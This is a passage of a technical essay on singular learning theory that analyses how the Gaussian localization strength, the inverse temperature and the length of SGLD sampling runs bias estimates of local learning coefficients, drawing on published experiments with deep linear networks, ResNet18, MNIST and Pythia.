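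WBIC(w*) = n·L_n(w*) + λ̃(w*)·log n + U_n·√(λ̃(w*)·log n/2) + O_p(1).

The first two terms match, so the local WBIC is a good estimator of the Gaussian free energy. Lau and colleagues warn that this does not make it a good estimator of the free energy of a ball. They conjecture that λ̃(w*) equals λ(w*) "given certain conditions on γ", and report that all their experiments suggest this. They leave the proof and the exact conditions to future work, and no proof seems to have appeared since.

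Both expansions start with n·L_n(w*), which is correct only if no parameter has lower population loss than w*. Under a prior that is positive everywhere, the leading term is n·L_n(w₀), where w₀ is a global minimizer of the population loss. If w* is only a local minimum, the difference between the two terms grows in proportion to n, so no constant λ̃ can account for it.

If w* is a global minimum, the expansions are Watanabe's, and λ̃(w*) is the global learning coefficient. So for any fixed γ, the conjecture is true at the most degenerate global minimizers and false at the others, at least on a compact parameter set where all global minimizers make the same predictions. Any condition that makes it true at other minima must let γ grow with n.

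The tests on deep linear networks could not have revealed the difference in the limit. They used the true parameters, which are global minima by construction, and exact sampling there at fixed γ would converge to the theoretical values even if the local coefficient were larger.

### A convergence theorem for small neighbourhoods

Elliott and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for reinforcement learning that applies to local minima. It assumes that no possible sequence of actions and outcomes earns more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds, for example, if the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy. For local minima that are not global, the theorem also requires relatively finite variance.

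Under these assumptions, when the tempered posterior is restricted to any sufficiently small neighbourhood U of such a minimum w*, the estimate converges in probability to λ(U), the smallest RLCT in U. The limit is taken as n grows, with β going to zero and nβ to infinity. At a global minimum, β need not go to zero, so the ordinary posterior with β = 1 also works.

The proof needs the restriction to U because it requires that no parameter in U have lower regret than w*. The restriction excludes any better minimum outside U, however large n becomes. The theorem thus confirms that the small-ball definition leads to a consistent estimator, but it does not cover a Gaussian localization term.

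Elliott and colleagues argue that the convergence result still applies to their practical estimator because its Gaussian is positive everywhere. They conclude that the variance σ² = 1/γ affects the speed of convergence but not the limit. The argument is sound if w* is a global minimum, but U is then the whole parameter space and the limit is the global coefficient. At a local minimum that is not global, the proof's requirement fails and the estimate goes to minus infinity.

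They also observe that for any given nβ, a small enough variance keeps all the samples inside U with high probability. This alone does not recover λ(U), because shrinking the variance at fixed nβ eventually drives λ̂ to zero, as the quadratic formula shows. The variance has to be small enough to exclude other minima but large enough for the loss to determine how the samples are distributed.

### Keeping nβ fixed

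Many recent studies fix t = nβ at a convenient number instead of letting it grow with the data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses 30, and Chen and Murfet report nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for experiments on Pythia-6.9B. With a million examples, β = 1/log n would make t more than 7,000 times larger than Chen and Murfet's value.

Watanabe's theorem does not cover a fixed nβ, although its constant β₀ is usually cited as the justification. The theorem keeps β₀ constant as n grows, whereas fixing nβ makes β₀ shrink towards zero like (log n)/n. Any temperature can be written as β₀/log n at a single n. With a million examples and nβ = 10, for instance, β₀ is about 0.00014. The theorem of Elliott and colleagues does not apply either, because it requires nβ to grow without limit.

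The estimate still converges as n grows, but to a different kind of quantity. The training loss approaches the population loss, so λ̂ approaches

t·(E[L(w)] − L(w*)), with w drawn in proportion to exp(−t·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²).

With a fixed localization strength, the estimator converges to the finite-scale value for the population loss as data grow. The sampling noise shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n, much faster than the 1/√(log n) in Watanabe's theorem. More data do not remove the errors from weak curvature, flat directions or multiplicity, which depend on t and γ.

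Fixing nβ at t also limits how much minima with lower loss can distort the estimate. Their weight no longer grows with n, and λ̂ cannot fall below −t·ΔL, where ΔL is now the gap to the lowest loss anywhere. For t = 10 and ΔL = 0.01, this bound is −0.1.

Chen and Murfet describe the inverse temperature t as a "resolution dial", because differences in loss much smaller than 1/t hardly affect where the samples go. They prove a bound on how much λ̂ changes when one removes the weaker patterns from the data distribution. One term in the bound is 2nβ·B, where B limits the resulting change in the loss. If B is 0.001, this term is 0.02 at nβ = 10 but 144 at nβ = 72,000. On this view, choosing a low nβ is a deliberate way to ignore the fine structure of the loss.

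However, the bound requires M·nβ < γ, where M is an upper limit on how fast the minibatch gradient changes, and therefore on the curvature. At the Pythia settings, M must be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements for large transformers, but cite a largest curvature of about 150 in a trained image network with 270,000 parameters. They suggest that halving nβ and doubling γ would bring the limit on M closer to such values.

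That change would also strengthen the localization. The condition M·nβ < γ puts every curvature below the threshold γ/t, so each direction contributes less than ¼ in the quadratic formula, instead of the ½ it would add to the learning coefficient. The theorem therefore covers only settings where the Gaussian outweighs the loss in every direction. In those settings, the quadratic formula gives less than half the true coefficient.

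## How strong localization must be to exclude neighbouring minima

If γ is fixed, the samples eventually move to any minimum that has lower loss or is more degenerate as the amount of data grows. γ must therefore grow with the amount of data to keep the estimate local. How fast it must grow depends on whether the neighbouring minimum has the same loss as w* or a lower one.

### A neighbour with the same loss

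Suppose w* has coefficient λ, and another minimizer with the same loss but a smaller coefficient λ′ lies at distance D. (If the other minimizers form a valley, D is the distance to its nearest point.) By the volume law, the integral of exp(−t·K) is proportional to t^(−λ) near w* and to t^(−λ′) near the neighbour. The Gaussian multiplies the neighbour's share by exp(−γD²/2). The neighbour's weight relative to that of w* is therefore

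C·t^(λ−λ′)·exp(−γD²/2),

where C depends on the shape of the loss and only weakly on γ. If we ignore C, the two weights are equal at

γ = 2(λ−λ′)·log t / D²,

and above this value the neighbour's weight falls exponentially. The same threshold follows from free energies. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives the gap between two basins with comparable training loss as the difference in their coefficients times log n. The Gaussian adds γD²/2 to the neighbour's free energy, and has to outweigh that gap (with log t in place of log n).

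The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. In a large network the samples may be much further than D from w*, but most of that distance is in directions that are free at both minima, so it affects both weights equally.

The constant C can matter at realistic n. For K = w₁²·w₂⁴ with w* at (0, 3) and a million examples, the formula gives a threshold of γ = 0.62. But C is about 10, so the weights are not equal until γ is about 1.2, which is why the estimate at γ = 1 was 0.34 rather than 0.50. At γ = 2 the estimate is 0.49. With a trillion examples, it is 0.39 at γ = 2 and 0.50 at γ = 3, so raising γ from 2 to 3 makes up for a millionfold increase in data.

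In a network, the difference λ − λ′ can be large. The grokking paper derives coefficients for small networks that learn addition modulo a prime p. For p = 53, its formulas give at least 2,783 for a network that has memorized the examples, and 79 per distinct hidden neuron for one that has learned the rule. If the second network uses 20 such neurons, the coefficients differ by about 1,200. For quadratic directions of curvature h, the exact calculation replaces log t with log(1 + t·h/γ). With the paper's settings of t = 30 and γ = 5 and curvatures near 1, the Gaussian excludes the more degenerate solution only if that solution is more than about 31 units away.

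### Letting γ grow with the data

If γ grows faster than log n, the weight of every equal-loss neighbour at a fixed distance tends to zero. But γ must also be weak enough for the loss to determine how the samples spread around w*. Where the loss grows as the p-th power of distance, γ must stay well below t^(2/p). The schedule γ = (log n)², for example, meets both requirements for every p, so λ̂ should converge to λ(w*) at any global minimum. This would be a candidate for the condition on γ that Lau and colleagues leave unspecified in their conjecture.

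The argument, in outline, uses a ball around w* whose radius r is small enough that no minimizer inside it is more degenerate than w*. Outside the ball, the Gaussian factor is at most exp(−γr²/4) times a wider Gaussian, and t·K·exp(−t·K) never exceeds 1/e. The outside region therefore contributes at most about exp(−γr²/4) to both the integral containing t·K and the normalizing integral. Inside the ball, K is at most a constant times the squared distance from w*, so the normalizing integral is at least of order (t + γ)^(−d/2). Relative to the normalizing integral, the outside contribution is then at most of order t^(d/2)·exp(−γr²/4), which tends to zero because γ grows faster than log t. If the loss is homogeneous of degree p around w*, the estimate from inside the ball depends only on t/γ^(p/2). This ratio grows without bound, so the estimate tends to λ(w*).

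A full proof needs two more steps. The first is to extend the argument to a general analytic loss. A resolution of singularities can turn K and the squared distance into products of powers in the same coordinates. The normalizing integral should then become a sum of terms t^(−a)·γ^b, up to logarithms, in which the smallest a is λ(w*), but the proof would have to show that the remainder stays small as γ grows. The second step is to replace the population loss used in the sketch with the training loss. Watanabe's bounds on the noise would then have to hold for a prior that changes with n, but his theorem assumes a fixed prior.

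If the global minimizers make different predictions, their training losses differ by order 1/√n, and γ must grow almost as fast as √n to exclude a minimizer that fits the training data better by chance. That growth is too fast if the loss near the minimum is flatter than a fourth power.

Even when the schedule works in the limit, it may need a great deal of data. Take K = w₁²·w₂⁴ again, with w* at (0, b). To exclude the origin, γ has to exceed log t/(2b²). The curvature at w* is 2b⁴, so γ must also stay below 2t·b⁴ for the steep direction to count. Both are possible only if

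t > log t / (4b⁶).

For b = 1 this holds at any sampling scale above 1. For b = 0.1 it requires t of about 4 million, which corresponds to 70 million examples at β = 1/log n. With less data, a Gaussian strong enough to exclude the origin also suppresses the direction the estimator is supposed to count.

### A neighbour with lower loss

If the neighbour's loss is lower than that of w* by ΔL, its relative weight gains a factor exp(t·ΔL). To exclude it, γ must satisfy

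γD²/2 > t·ΔL + (λ−λ′)·log t,

again ignoring constants. The loss term soon dominates. At t = 72,000 and with coefficients that differ by 10, it is the larger one as soon as ΔL exceeds 0.0016. The requirement is then approximately γ > 2t·ΔL/D², so γ has to grow in proportion to t.

Set γ = c·t with c constant. The localized posterior becomes proportional to exp(−t·G(w)), where

G(w) = L(w) + (c/2)·‖w − w*‖².

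Let c₀ be the largest value of 2(L(w*) − L(w))/‖w − w*‖² over all w. It is finite because no parameter close to a local minimum has lower loss. For any c above c₀, w* is the only global minimum of G.

We can now use Laplace's method, which approximates an integral of exp(−t·G) at large t by expanding G to second order around its minimum. The Hessian of G at w* is H + cI, where I is the identity matrix. This is positive definite even if H has zero eigenvalues, so the posterior approaches a Gaussian with covariance (H + cI)⁻¹/t. The mean excess loss is half the trace of H times this covariance. Multiplying by t gives

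λ̂ → ½·tr(H(H + cI)⁻¹) = ½·Σ h_i/(h_i + c).

This is the quadratic formula at γ = c·t, and it is the exact limit for any smooth loss. The samples stay within a distance of order 1/√t, where higher-order terms vanish, so directions flatter than quadratic contribute nothing. Muta and Imaizumi's bound implies that the limit is always smaller than the local learning coefficient.

If γ/t instead tends to a value below c₀, including zero, the samples move to a region of lower loss and λ̂ goes to minus infinity. If γ/t grows without bound, λ̂ goes to zero. If γ/t tends to exactly c₀, the samples may split between w* and a point of lower loss, but those at the lower point can only reduce the estimate. If γ/t has no limit, finite or infinite, the same reasoning applies to every subsequence that has one. So under exact sampling, no schedule for γ recovers λ(w*) at a local minimum that is not global.

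Elliott and colleagues write that the estimator can be interpreted as an approximation to the true coefficient near any local minimum. With a Gaussian localization term and exact sampling, this holds in the limit only at global minima. Barajas-Solano claims that the estimate is positive at a local minimum. This becomes true in the limit if γ/t stays above c₀ and H is not zero, but the estimate is still too small.

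The shortfall can be negligible or severe, depending on the curvatures. For the two valleys shaped like x², three units apart, with the other valley 0.001 lower, c₀ is about 0.0002 and the limit just above it is 0.4999. With a million examples, γ = 20 gives an estimate of 0.50, whereas γ = 1 gave −72. Adding a parameter y that contributes y⁴ to the loss in both valleys raises the coefficient by ¼. With a million examples and γ = 20, y contributes 0.24 to the estimate. With a trillion examples, γ has to exceed 8 million to exclude the lower valley, and y then contributes only 0.002.

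If the loss stayed quadratic, moving a distance D along a direction with curvature h would raise it by hD²/2. This rise equals ΔL at the threshold curvature, 2ΔL/D². A Gaussian strong enough to exclude a minimum at distance D whose loss is lower by ΔL therefore also suppresses every direction in which the loss would rise by less than ΔL over the same distance.

### A line and a point

The accurate estimates that Lau and colleagues obtained with γ = 0.2 came from a loss with two kinds of minimizer close together:

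K = 2(w₁ − 1)²·(w₁² + w₂²)⁴.

The minimizers are the line w₁ = 1, with learning coefficient 1/2, and the origin, with learning coefficient 1/4. The researchers centred the Gaussian either at (1, 0.3), which is on the line, or at the origin. The squared distance between these two centres is 1.09. They ran 5,000 full-batch steps of size 0.0001 at t = 145.

The Gaussian cannot explain why the estimates were accurate. At γ = 0.2 it lowers the weight at distance 1 only to e^(−0.1), or 0.90. By the formula for equal losses, excluding the origin from the line's estimate requires γ above 2·¼·log(145)/1.09, or about 2.3. Moving the centre from the line to the origin changes the relative weight of the two by a factor of only about 1.2, so exact sampling would give almost the same estimate from either centre. Numerical integration, ignoring noise in the data, gives these values:

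| γ | Centre (1, 0.3), λ = 0.50 | Centre (0, 0), λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 2.3 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.001 |

At γ = 0.2, about four fifths of the weight is around the origin in both cases. At γ = 10, the estimate on the line is too high because many samples lie on the low ridge between the line and the origin, where t·K reaches about 2. At γ = 100, the Gaussian keeps the samples off the ridge but also reduces the estimate at the origin almost to zero. No value of γ in the table gives an accurate estimate at both centres.

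The two sets of estimates probably stayed apart because of where the runs started and how long they lasted. On the straight path from the line to the origin at w₂ = 0, t·K peaks at 1.9 at w₁ = 0.8. A barrier this low delays a sampler but doesn't stop it. Kramers' formula, which estimates how often random motion crosses a barrier, gives about three crossings per unit of chain time (step size times number of steps) at w₂ = 0, about one at w₂ = 0.3, and hardly any beyond 0.5. The formula is rough for such a low barrier, but each run lasted only 0.5 units, so many runs from the line probably ended before they crossed, and others crossed late. In much longer runs with the same γ, the estimates on the line should fall towards 0.34. The experiment shows that short runs can give different estimates at the two minimizers, but it is not evidence that the localized posterior does.

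### Raising γ or raising nβ

Published advice on these two settings conflicts. When a run diverges or falls into a region of lower loss, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, lowering the step size, and lengthening the run until the loss levels off. The grokking paper treats γ as optional, warns that it stabilizes runs but "changes the target", and prefers raising nβ first.

Values of γ from 1 to 10 keep the bias small in many directions but exclude few lower minima. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, γ = 10 excludes a minimum at distance 1 only if its loss is lower by less than 0.00007. At distance 10 the limit is 0.007. Smaller steps and longer runs can fix numerical errors, but smaller steps do not change the distribution that the sampler approaches, and a longer run gives it more time to find the lower minimum. If the localized posterior puts more mass on the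 lower region, levelling off means that the samples have moved there.

Lau and colleagues estimated coefficients during the training of ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They used γ = 1, and the 50,000 training images give t of about 4,600, so the localization term excludes a minimum at distance 10 only if its loss is lower by less than about 0.011. Some runs gave negative estimates or diverged, and the researchers removed them by hand. They report that these runs were rare and that removing them only widened the error bars. But filtering out negative values removes only some of the runs that show weak localization. It keeps those in which a partial move to lower loss reduced the estimate without making it negative.

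A much larger γ is not a safe default either. Lau and colleagues tested γ at 10, 100 and 1,000 on MNIST and found that strong localization distorted the estimates in a similar way to short runs, which gave values that were too low.

The grokking paper is right that γ changes the target. It also argues that a larger nβ reduces the bias by concentrating the samples near the minimum, while a small nβ risks crossing into other basins. Whether a larger nβ helps depends on the neighbouring minimum. Raising nβ exponentially lowers the neighbour's weight if its loss is higher than that of w*, but increases its weight if its loss is lower, or if its loss is the same and its learning coefficient is smaller.

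A larger t also raises the barriers between minima, so a run of limited length is less likely to cross them. The advice can therefore keep an estimate local even when exact sampling would not. With γ = 0, however, the sampled distribution no longer depends on w*. Exact sampling would then give the same average loss from every starting point, and the result could be local only if the run were too short to reach other minima.

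The paper also suggests estimating at several temperatures, fitting a straight line to the estimates as a function of 1/log(nβ), and taking the intercept. This corrects the error from multiplicity, which is linear in 1/log(nβ). However, the intercept can be wrong when a neighbouring minimum gains weight as t rises. For w₁²·w₂⁴ with w* at (0, 3) and γ = 1, the exact estimates fall from 0.42 to 0.34 as t rises from 145 to 72,000. A line fitted to the four values in that range has an intercept of 0.29, which is closer to the origin's coefficient of 0.25 than to the local coefficient of 0.50.

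Researchers often choose the localization strength γ for reasons unrelated to neighbouring minima. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses γ values of 1 and 5 in runs of 400 to 2,000 steps, after tuning the settings for numerical stability. The quick-start example in DevInterp's *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability* sets nβ to 30 and passes no value for γ. The documentation warns that all sampling is sensitive to such settings.

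*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which estimates how individual training examples affect a network's losses, searched a much wider range of γ, from 0.01 to a million. It first narrowed the range by matching learning coefficient estimates to known values in deep linear networks. This calibration can detect a γ that suppresses the loss, but not one too weak to exclude a lower minimum, because deep linear networks with squared error have no local minima above the global one. The final choice, γ = 5,000, best matched the effects of leaving out single examples, which is a different aim from recovering λ(w*).

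Given these formulas, it makes sense to choose γ and t together. The nearest minimum to be excluded sets a lower bound on γ, and the flattest direction that should count sets an upper bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper one, changing γ alone cannot satisfy both. Since the distances and losses of neighbouring minima are usually unknown, one can run gradient descent from a few of the samples and check whether it returns to the loss of w*. A lower loss is a clear warning that the samples may have reached another minimum, though a return to the same loss does not rule out a neighbour with equal loss.

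Comparisons between checkpoints can be less sensitive to γ than the estimates themselves. Cai used the noise-corrected variance estimator to track five MNIST networks during training, at four Gaussian widths each. In 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width, the estimate fell early in training and rose later. This agreement supports the pattern over the tested widths, but it does not show that any of the estimates equals the local learning coefficient.

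## The length of the sampling run as a second localizer

The estimates in the previous sections mostly assume exact sampling. A real chain starts at w* and takes a limited number of small steps, so it may stop before it has spread as far as the loss and the Gaussian allow. A short run then lowers the estimate in much the same way as a large γ does. In several published experiments, the length of the run limits the spread far more than the Gaussian does.

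### How far a chain spreads

Take one quadratic direction with curvature h, let x be the displacement along it, and write a = t·h + γ. For small steps, each Langevin update multiplies the mean of x² by about 1 − ε·a and adds ε. The chain starts at x = 0, so after T steps, at chain time τ = εT,

E[x²] = (1 − e^(−aτ))/a.

Multiplying by t·h/2 gives the direction's contribution to λ̂ at the end of the run:

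½·[t·h/(t·h + γ)]·(1 − exp(−(t·h + γ)·τ)).

The part before the last bracket is the value under exact sampling, and the last bracket is the fraction of that value the chain has reached. In a flat direction, where (t·h + γ)·τ is small, the contribution is about ½·t·h·τ. Exact sampling with a Gaussian of strength 1/τ would give nearly the same value, so a short run acts roughly like extra localization of strength 1/τ.

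The cutoff from a finite run is sharper than a Gaussian's. When γ is negligible, a direction with t·h = 10/τ contributes 0.50, whereas a Gaussian of strength 1/τ would reduce its contribution to 0.45. At t·h = 0.1/τ, the contribution is about 0.05 in both cases.

These values are for the end of the run. Averaging over all the steps halves the contribution of a flat direction, as if 1/τ were twice as large. Discarding the first 90% of the steps and averaging over the rest reduces it by only 5%.

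The number of steps, T, also limits which curvatures a chain can detect. The chain diverges unless ε·(t·h + γ) is below 4 in the steepest direction, where h = h_max. So τ is less than 4T/(t·h_max), and the curvature at which the run begins to suppress a direction, 1/(t·τ), is at least h_max/(4T). With 3,000 steps, this bound is 1/12,000 of the steepest curvature. More data cannot lower it, because a larger t requires smaller steps.

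### Chain times in published experiments

The table applies the formula to settings that Lau and colleagues published, with t = n/log n. The last two columns show the curvature at which a direction contributes roughly half its full amount, first accounting only for the Gaussian term (γ/t) and then also for the length of the run ((γ + 1/τ)/t).

| Experiment | Step size × steps | 1/τ | γ | Threshold, Gaussian only | Threshold, with run |
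|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 2·10⁻⁷ × 3,000 | 1,700 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.36 |
| Deep linear, about 1,000 parameters | 5·10⁻⁷ × 10,000 | 200 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.023 |
| Deep linear, about 100 million parameters | 2·10⁻⁸ × 50,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.014 |
| MNIST | 10⁻⁵ × 400 | 250 | 100 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Monomials in two parameters | 5·10⁻⁴ × 10,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

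For ResNet18 and the deep linear networks, the Gaussian has almost no effect on the estimate, but the length of the sampling run has a large effect. In the quadratic approximation, removing the Gaussian would change the ResNet18 estimate by less than 0.1%. A direction with curvature 0.01 would contribute 0.49 to the ResNet18 estimate under exact sampling, but it contributes only 0.014 after 3,000 steps.

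The samples also stay much closer to w* than γ alone would keep them. In a network with 100 million parameters, γ = 1 allows a distance of up to 10,000, but a chain time of 0.001 allows only about 316. For MNIST, the limit at the end of the run is about 78 instead of 137.

Lau and colleagues kept the sampler's settings the same within each set of ResNet18 experiments so that the estimates would be comparable, but the settings differ between sets. To study L² regularization, they used 2,000 steps of size 5·10⁻⁸, which raises 1/τ to 10,000. The curvature threshold is then about six times higher than in the learning-rate experiments, so comparing estimates between the two sets would be risky.

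The Gaussian can also be the tighter limit. For a two-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters, Lau and colleagues used γ = 100, a step size of 0.001 and 200 draws per chain. If each draw is one step, 1/τ is 5, well below γ.

### The MNIST sweep

In the MNIST experiment, Lau and colleagues combined γ = 10, 100 and 1,000 with chains of 100 to 1,000 steps. The networks came from 80 training runs with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 80 with entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find flatter regions. A large γ distorted the estimates in much the same way as a short chain.

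They judged 100 steps to be too few. As the chains got longer, the estimates rose, possibly towards a finite limit, and varied less. The main finding, that entropy-SGD reaches minima with lower estimates, was fairly robust to both settings.

The chain-time formula predicts this pattern. At a step size of 10⁻⁵, 1/τ falls from 1,000 to 100 as the number of steps rises from 100 to 1,000. Throughout this range, the Gaussian with γ = 10 therefore localizes the chain less strongly than the run length does, while the one with γ = 1,000 localizes it at least as strongly. With the loss averaged over all steps, as in the pseudocode, the contribution of a nearly flat direction should grow 9.7-fold between 100 and 1,000 steps at γ = 10, but only 7.6-fold at γ = 100 and 2.4-fold at γ = 1,000.

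The estimates at γ = 10 should thus keep rising as long as the sampler has flatter directions left to explore. If they level off by 1,000 steps, when the threshold is 0.02, the network has few curvatures just below that value.

### Why short runs worked for deep linear networks

The main evidence that the estimator is accurate in large models is that its estimates closely match Aoyagi's theoretical values for deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues tested about 100 random networks at most sizes and 54 at the largest. Furman and Lau report that the estimates remained accurate when the chain started from a parameter found by training instead of the true one.

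Larger networks needed smaller steps to remain stable. From the smallest networks to the largest, the step size fell by a factor of 25 while the number of steps rose only by a factor of 5, so the chain time fell by a factor of 5.

Short runs can still succeed because the loss is steep. The inputs were uniform between −10 and 10, so their mean square is 33. Suppose each layer roughly preserves the length of its input, and the loss is the squared error summed over the outputs. Changing one layer by a matrix of norm x then typically raises the loss by about 33·x², which is a curvature of 67. With a million examples, t·h is about 4.8 million, and a chain with steps of 2·10⁻⁸ needs only about ten steps to spread in that direction. The run had 50,000. (The paper gives the weights a variance of 1, but in layers of 500 units or more this would make the loss so steep that the chain diverged. The code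 probably used smaller weights.)

The chains would take far longer to equilibrate in directions where the loss is completely flat, but those directions add nothing to the estimate. The success of these runs therefore shows only that the chains equilibrated in enough of the directions that contribute to the estimate, not that they sampled the localized posterior. In a network with many small curvatures, even that may not happen.

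Another weakness of the comparison is that the theoretical values are global coefficients. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that these are only lower bounds on the local coefficients at the random parameters Lau and colleagues used. If the true local coefficients were higher and the short runs lowered the estimates, the two errors would partly cancel. They are unlikely to cancel so well across five orders of magnitude in network size, but the test cannot rule out smaller errors of this kind.

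### A benchmark with known local coefficients

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by constructing deep linear networks whose local coefficients they could calculate. They generated "special" parameters, which have the smallest coefficient of any optimal parameter, and "generic" ones, which are usually less degenerate. They ran each of five samplers for 50,000 steps at γ = 1 and used only the last tenth of each run.

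Ordinary Langevin sampling gave accurate estimates at the generic parameters but consistently low ones at the special parameters. Increasing the step size did not help much there and made more runs fail numerically. In the larger networks, which were tested only at special parameters, the step sizes that gave the right average also made many runs diverge.

Flat directions offer a likely explanation. At a special parameter of a network with N layers of width d, each weight matrix is, after a change of basis, the identity on r dimensions and zero on the other Δ = d − r. Aoyagi's formula then simplifies to

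λ ≈ r·(2d − r)/2 + Δ²·(N + 1)/(4N).

The first term is half the rank of the Hessian, and the second comes from directions with zero curvature. If r is a quarter of the width and the network has many layers, the second term is about 40% of the coefficient.

In the spare dimensions, the loss depends on the product of N blocks that all start at zero, so it rises as the 2N-th power of the displacement. At first the chain moves freely there, and after chain time τ each entry of a block has variance τ and each entry of the product has variance Δ^(N−1)·τ^N. With Δ = 10, t = 72,000, and the inputs and chain time (τ = 0.005) that Lau and colleagues used for their small networks, free motion would raise t times the loss by 600 per entry of the product for two layers, 30 for three and 0.08 for five. The theoretical contribution is about 0.3 to 0.4 per entry. The loss therefore starts to confine the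 samples well before the run ends with two or three layers, but with five it has hardly affected them by the end.

### Giving each parameter its own step size

RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which adapt the step size of each parameter, were the most reliable samplers in the larger networks. They gave accurate estimates and ranked the networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. Their rankings were correct even at step sizes too small for accurate estimates, which suggests that short runs can preserve the order of estimates even when they lower every estimate.

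RMSPropSGLD keeps a running average v_i of the squared gradient for each parameter and uses the step size

ε_i = ε/(√v_i + a),

where a is now a small constant that prevents division by zero. The variance of the noise is also ε_i. If the step sizes stayed fixed, they would act as an ordinary preconditioner, and each parameter would have its own chain time, τ_i = ε_i·T. Parameters with small gradients take larger steps and have more time to spread.

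The gain can be large. Near a minimum, the typical gradient along a direction of curvature h is often proportional to √h. This holds for the gradient from the sampler's own spread, and for minibatch noise if its variance is proportional to the curvature. The step size is then proportional to 1/√h, so the number of steps needed to equilibrate grows like 1/√h instead of 1/h as directions get flatter. If a run with equal step sizes could cover curvatures differing by a factor of 10,000, a run of the same length with these step sizes could cover a factor of 100 million, until the constant a limits the step size. This works only if the flat directions roughly line up with individual parameters, because a flat combination of several steep parameters moves in the small steps assigned to those parameters.

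Adaptive step sizes can also introduce error. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that both adaptive samplers overestimated the coefficient at generic parameters, and could not explain why. One possible cause is that the step sizes depend on recent gradients and shrink where the loss is steep, so the chain spends too long there and samples higher losses too often. A correction term can remove this bias, but the published pseudocode does not include one. In the small networks where Hitchcock and Hoogland compared both kinds of parameter, two samplers that use momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT, performed best overall.

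They also tested an attention head in a four-layer transformer, where the true coefficient is unknown. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training at different step sizes, but ordinary Langevin sampling did not. Some of this inconsistency may come from chain time, because a larger step size at a fixed number of steps lengthens the chain time and weakens the effective localization. Ordinary Langevin sampling can also return wrong values that look plausible, whereas RMSPropSGLD fails obviously when its step size is too large.

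### Slow crossing between minima

A short run can also improve an estimate by keeping the chain away from other minima. Under exact sampling, the weight of a neighbouring minimum depends on its loss, its degeneracy and its distance. The time a chain needs to get there depends mainly on the barrier in between. For this sampler, Kramers' formula gives an average waiting time of about

4π·e^(tB) / (t·√(h₀·h_b)),

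where B is the height of the barrier, h₀ is the curvature at the minimum and h_b is the size of the downward curvature at the top. With many parameters, the time also depends on how narrow the pass is.

Because the typical crossing time grows exponentially with barrier height, even low barriers can confine a run. With t = 72,000 and both curvatures equal to 1, a run with chain time 0.001 typically crosses barriers up to about 0.00002 in loss. A run a thousand times longer crosses barriers only up to about 0.0001.

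In the earlier example with two valleys three units apart, the exact estimate for a million examples was −72. The barrier between them is 2.25 high, so t·B is about 330 with a thousand examples and 160,000 with a million. A chain with small steps would never cross it, so a real run would return 0.50, the local coefficient.

If a chain equilibrates within one basin before leaving it, its samples come approximately from the posterior restricted to that basin, which is the kind of distribution the convergence theorem for small neighbourhoods covers. No choice of γ makes exact sampling recover λ(w*) at a local minimum with a lower neighbour, but a run of suitable length can come close. The run has to be long enough for the chain to spread in every direction that should count, but shorter than the waiting time to cross the barrier. As t grows, the waiting time grows exponentially and the time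 needed to spread shrinks, so having more data widens the range of suitable lengths.

Where there is no barrier, how local the chain stays depends on how short its chain time is. For K = w₁²·w₂⁴ with w* at (0, 3), the chain can drift along the valley to the more degenerate origin. Near the valley floor, w₂² falls on average by one per unit of chain time, so the chain takes about nine units to reach the origin at any large t. With a million examples, the steepest direction limits the step size to 3.4·10⁻⁷, so the drift takes at least 26 million steps. A typical run would therefore give a learning coefficient estimate of about 0.50, although exact sampling at γ = 1 gives 0.34. The line-and-point experiment in the previous section probably gave separate estimates for a similar reason.

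Furman and Lau write that too many steps "will never degrade accuracy", which is true only if the localized posterior stays near w*. Lau and colleagues give similar advice, but they also suggest shortening the chain as one way to fix negative estimates, and warn that a shorter chain may explore too little.

Hitchcock and Hoogland call the region that such chains explore in practice their "effective support", and they consider what determines it a central open question. The chain-time formula gives the answer for quadratic directions, and barriers explain part of the rest. There is still no general theorem for degenerate losses.

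### Checks on a sampling run

A published estimate should include t, γ, τ, the share of the run that was discarded, and any rule for adapting step sizes. Comparing γ with 1/τ then shows which sets the tighter limit in flat directions.

The most direct test is to change γ and T separately while keeping the step size fixed. If doubling T raises the estimate and changing γ does nothing, the run is too short for the Gaussian to matter. If the estimate changes with γ but not with T, the Gaussian is confining the chain. A sudden fall in the estimate in a longer run suggests that the chain has reached a region of lower loss. Halving ε while doubling T keeps τ the same, so any change in the estimate beyond sampling noise comes from the step size.

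A flat loss trace is weaker evidence, and Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. Suppose the estimate grows like τ^0.6, as it would for a network with the curvature spectrum that Ji and colleagues measured in Pythia-1B. It would then rise by only about 6% over the last tenth of the run, which is easy to miss in a noisy trace, but doubling the run would raise it by 52%. Agreement between chains doesn't rule out an underestimate either, because if the chains all start at w* and run for the same time, they can all be too short.

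The integration-by-parts identity, whose two terms add up to the number of parameters d under exact sampling, offers a more specific test. During a run with small steps and exact gradients, the shortfall has a simple meaning:

d − t·E[(w − w*)·∇L_n] − γ·E‖w − w*‖² = the rate at which E‖w − w*‖² grows with chain time.

This holds for any smooth loss because, in the update rule, the noise adds d to the squared distance per unit of chain time and the gradient terms account for any slower growth. Plotting the squared distance from w* against chain time is therefore a version of the test that takes little compute. If the plot still rises with a slope close to d, the chain is spreading freely in most directions. If it has levelled off, the chain has probably equilibrated in the region it has explored.

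An estimate can fail this test and still be accurate. In the largest deep linear networks, the estimates were accurate even though a completely flat direction reached only 0.1% of the variance that the Gaussian allows. A chain confined to one basin can also satisfy the identity almost exactly, so passing the test does not rule out a better minimum behind a barrier.

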